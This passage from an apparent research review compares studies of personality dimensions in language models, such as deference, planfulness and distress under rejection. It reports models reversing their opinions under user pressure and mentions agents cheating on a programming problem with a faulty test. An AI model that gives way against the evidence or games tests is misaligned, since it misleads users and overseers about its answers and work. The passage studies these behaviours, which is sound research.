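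| Openness | Boldness, in unusual ideas and wording | Energetic, in its words about curiosity | None |
| Agreeableness | Deference, in part | Responsible, as courtesy | Compliance with opinions; sociality |
| Conscientiousness | Guardedness, as caution | Planful and deliberate | Compliance with format rules |
| No close counterpart | Responsiveness, verbosity | Talkative, absolutist | Reactivity to changes in wording |

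The closest agreement is on a dimension of giving way to users. It appears as deference in Contreras's study and as compliance in Jeong's, and users' descriptions of GPT-3 produced a similar dimension, subservience. The evidence conflicts on how readily models give way. Every model in Contreras's study rejected a deferential description of itself, with scores between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5, while five of Jeong's nine post-trained models reversed their opinions at least half of the time. The two studies tested different models, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a model's description of itself is a poor measure of whether it gives way in an argument.

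Neither factor analysis recovered the Big Five. Boldness combines parts of extraversion and openness, and the behavior closest to agreeableness is split among courtesy, warmth and giving way. "Planful" and "deliberate" overlap with conscientiousness but are not the same trait, because they leave out much of it, such as keeping promises and finishing what one starts.

### Results that the methods decided

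None of the three sets includes a dimension of negative emotion, although Gemma's distress under repeated rejection is one of the clearest measured differences between models. The method behind each set explains at least part of the absence.

Contreras wrote his statements to describe observable behavior, avoiding inner states and words like "enjoy". An affective dimension therefore couldn't emerge, so its absence isn't evidence of whether models have feelings.

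The questionnaire did cover some behavior that goes with anxiety in people, such as apologizing and dwelling on the worst case. Nine statements about such behavior remained, spread over four factors. This is weak evidence that anxious-looking habits don't form one dimension in models' self-descriptions. But Contreras had put sensitivity to criticism, the tendency closest to what Soligo and colleagues provoked in Gemma, in a group of statements about agreeing with users.

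Zhao and colleagues tested negative emotional tone, but it didn't pass their filters, although positive tone and positive emotion did. The filters detect differences in averages over many ordinary tasks, and a readiness to react may hardly affect those averages. Suppose one agent breaks down in 1% of its runs and another never does. Nearly all of the variation is then within the first agent, so the feature fails the third filter, even though the difference could matter a great deal to anyone affected by a breakdown.

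Resilience is the closest to emotional stability, but Jeong measured only the quality of the answers. A model that expressed despair at length and then solved the problem could count as resilient. Gemma 3 4B tied for the highest resilience score, .97, even though it belongs to the family that Soligo and colleagues found easily distressed. They tested a larger version, so the small one may be calmer, but Jeong's score doesn't measure that.

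The methods also influenced which dimensions did appear. Many of the features behind the planful factor measure how likely planning is to follow another action, such as evaluating or deciding. An agent that plans in 90% of its steps will have high values for nearly all of these features, so they are bound to form a factor. The two factors for action explain 78% of the variation in their features, but much of that comes from counting the same habit in several ways.

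Because Zhao and colleagues analyzed actions and language separately, they also could not have found a factor like human extraversion, which combines how people talk with what they do. Even if agents that wrote "we" also asked their users more questions, the two habits would have ended up in different factors.

### What a dimension for models has to do

A useful dimension should appear in more than one kind of task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your LLM, Your Style* with 3,200 scenarios about 20 behavior patterns taken from human questionnaires, such as organization, modesty and financial risk-taking. In each scenario, a model had to choose between two sensible ways of acting, either when deciding for itself, advising a user or carrying out a task.

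A model's profile over the 20 patterns was very stable within one kind of prompt, with an average correlation of .93 between two halves of the scenarios. The average correlation was .76 between different kinds of prompt and .63 between first-person decisions and tasks. A model that answers that it would sort its own papers carefully may therefore be less careful when someone asks it to sort a folder.

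These correlations don't show that the models differ from one another. If all nine models in this part of the study were organized, modest and averse to financial risk, each would have a stable profile, but the profiles would be the same. A dimension also has to separate models, preferably most of them and not only one or two outliers. Planful does this fairly well, but Deference does it poorly because nearly every model rated itself at the bottom of the scale. Distress under rejection has so far separated only Gemma and Gemini from the rest.

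Different methods should also rank the models in much the same order. Contreras's statements and scenarios don't. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared models' questionnaire answers with their choices in the scenarios. The two differed by 22.7 percentage points on average, and by 47.5 for acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than their choices were. Planful hasn't been tested this way, because one language model supplied all the labels. Human annotators could label a few hundred steps from each of 20 agents. If their labels ranked the agents in much the same order as the model's labels did, the weak agreement on single steps would matter less.

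Finally, the dimension has to predict conduct that researchers didn't use to define it. Otherwise, calling an agent planful only means that it states plans. Researchers could check this with Vaid's programming problem, in which one visible test contains a wrong answer. Planfulness would describe more than an agent's style of working if planful agents were more likely than others of similar age and ability to report the faulty test instead of cheating, but not if they cheated just as often and announced it first.
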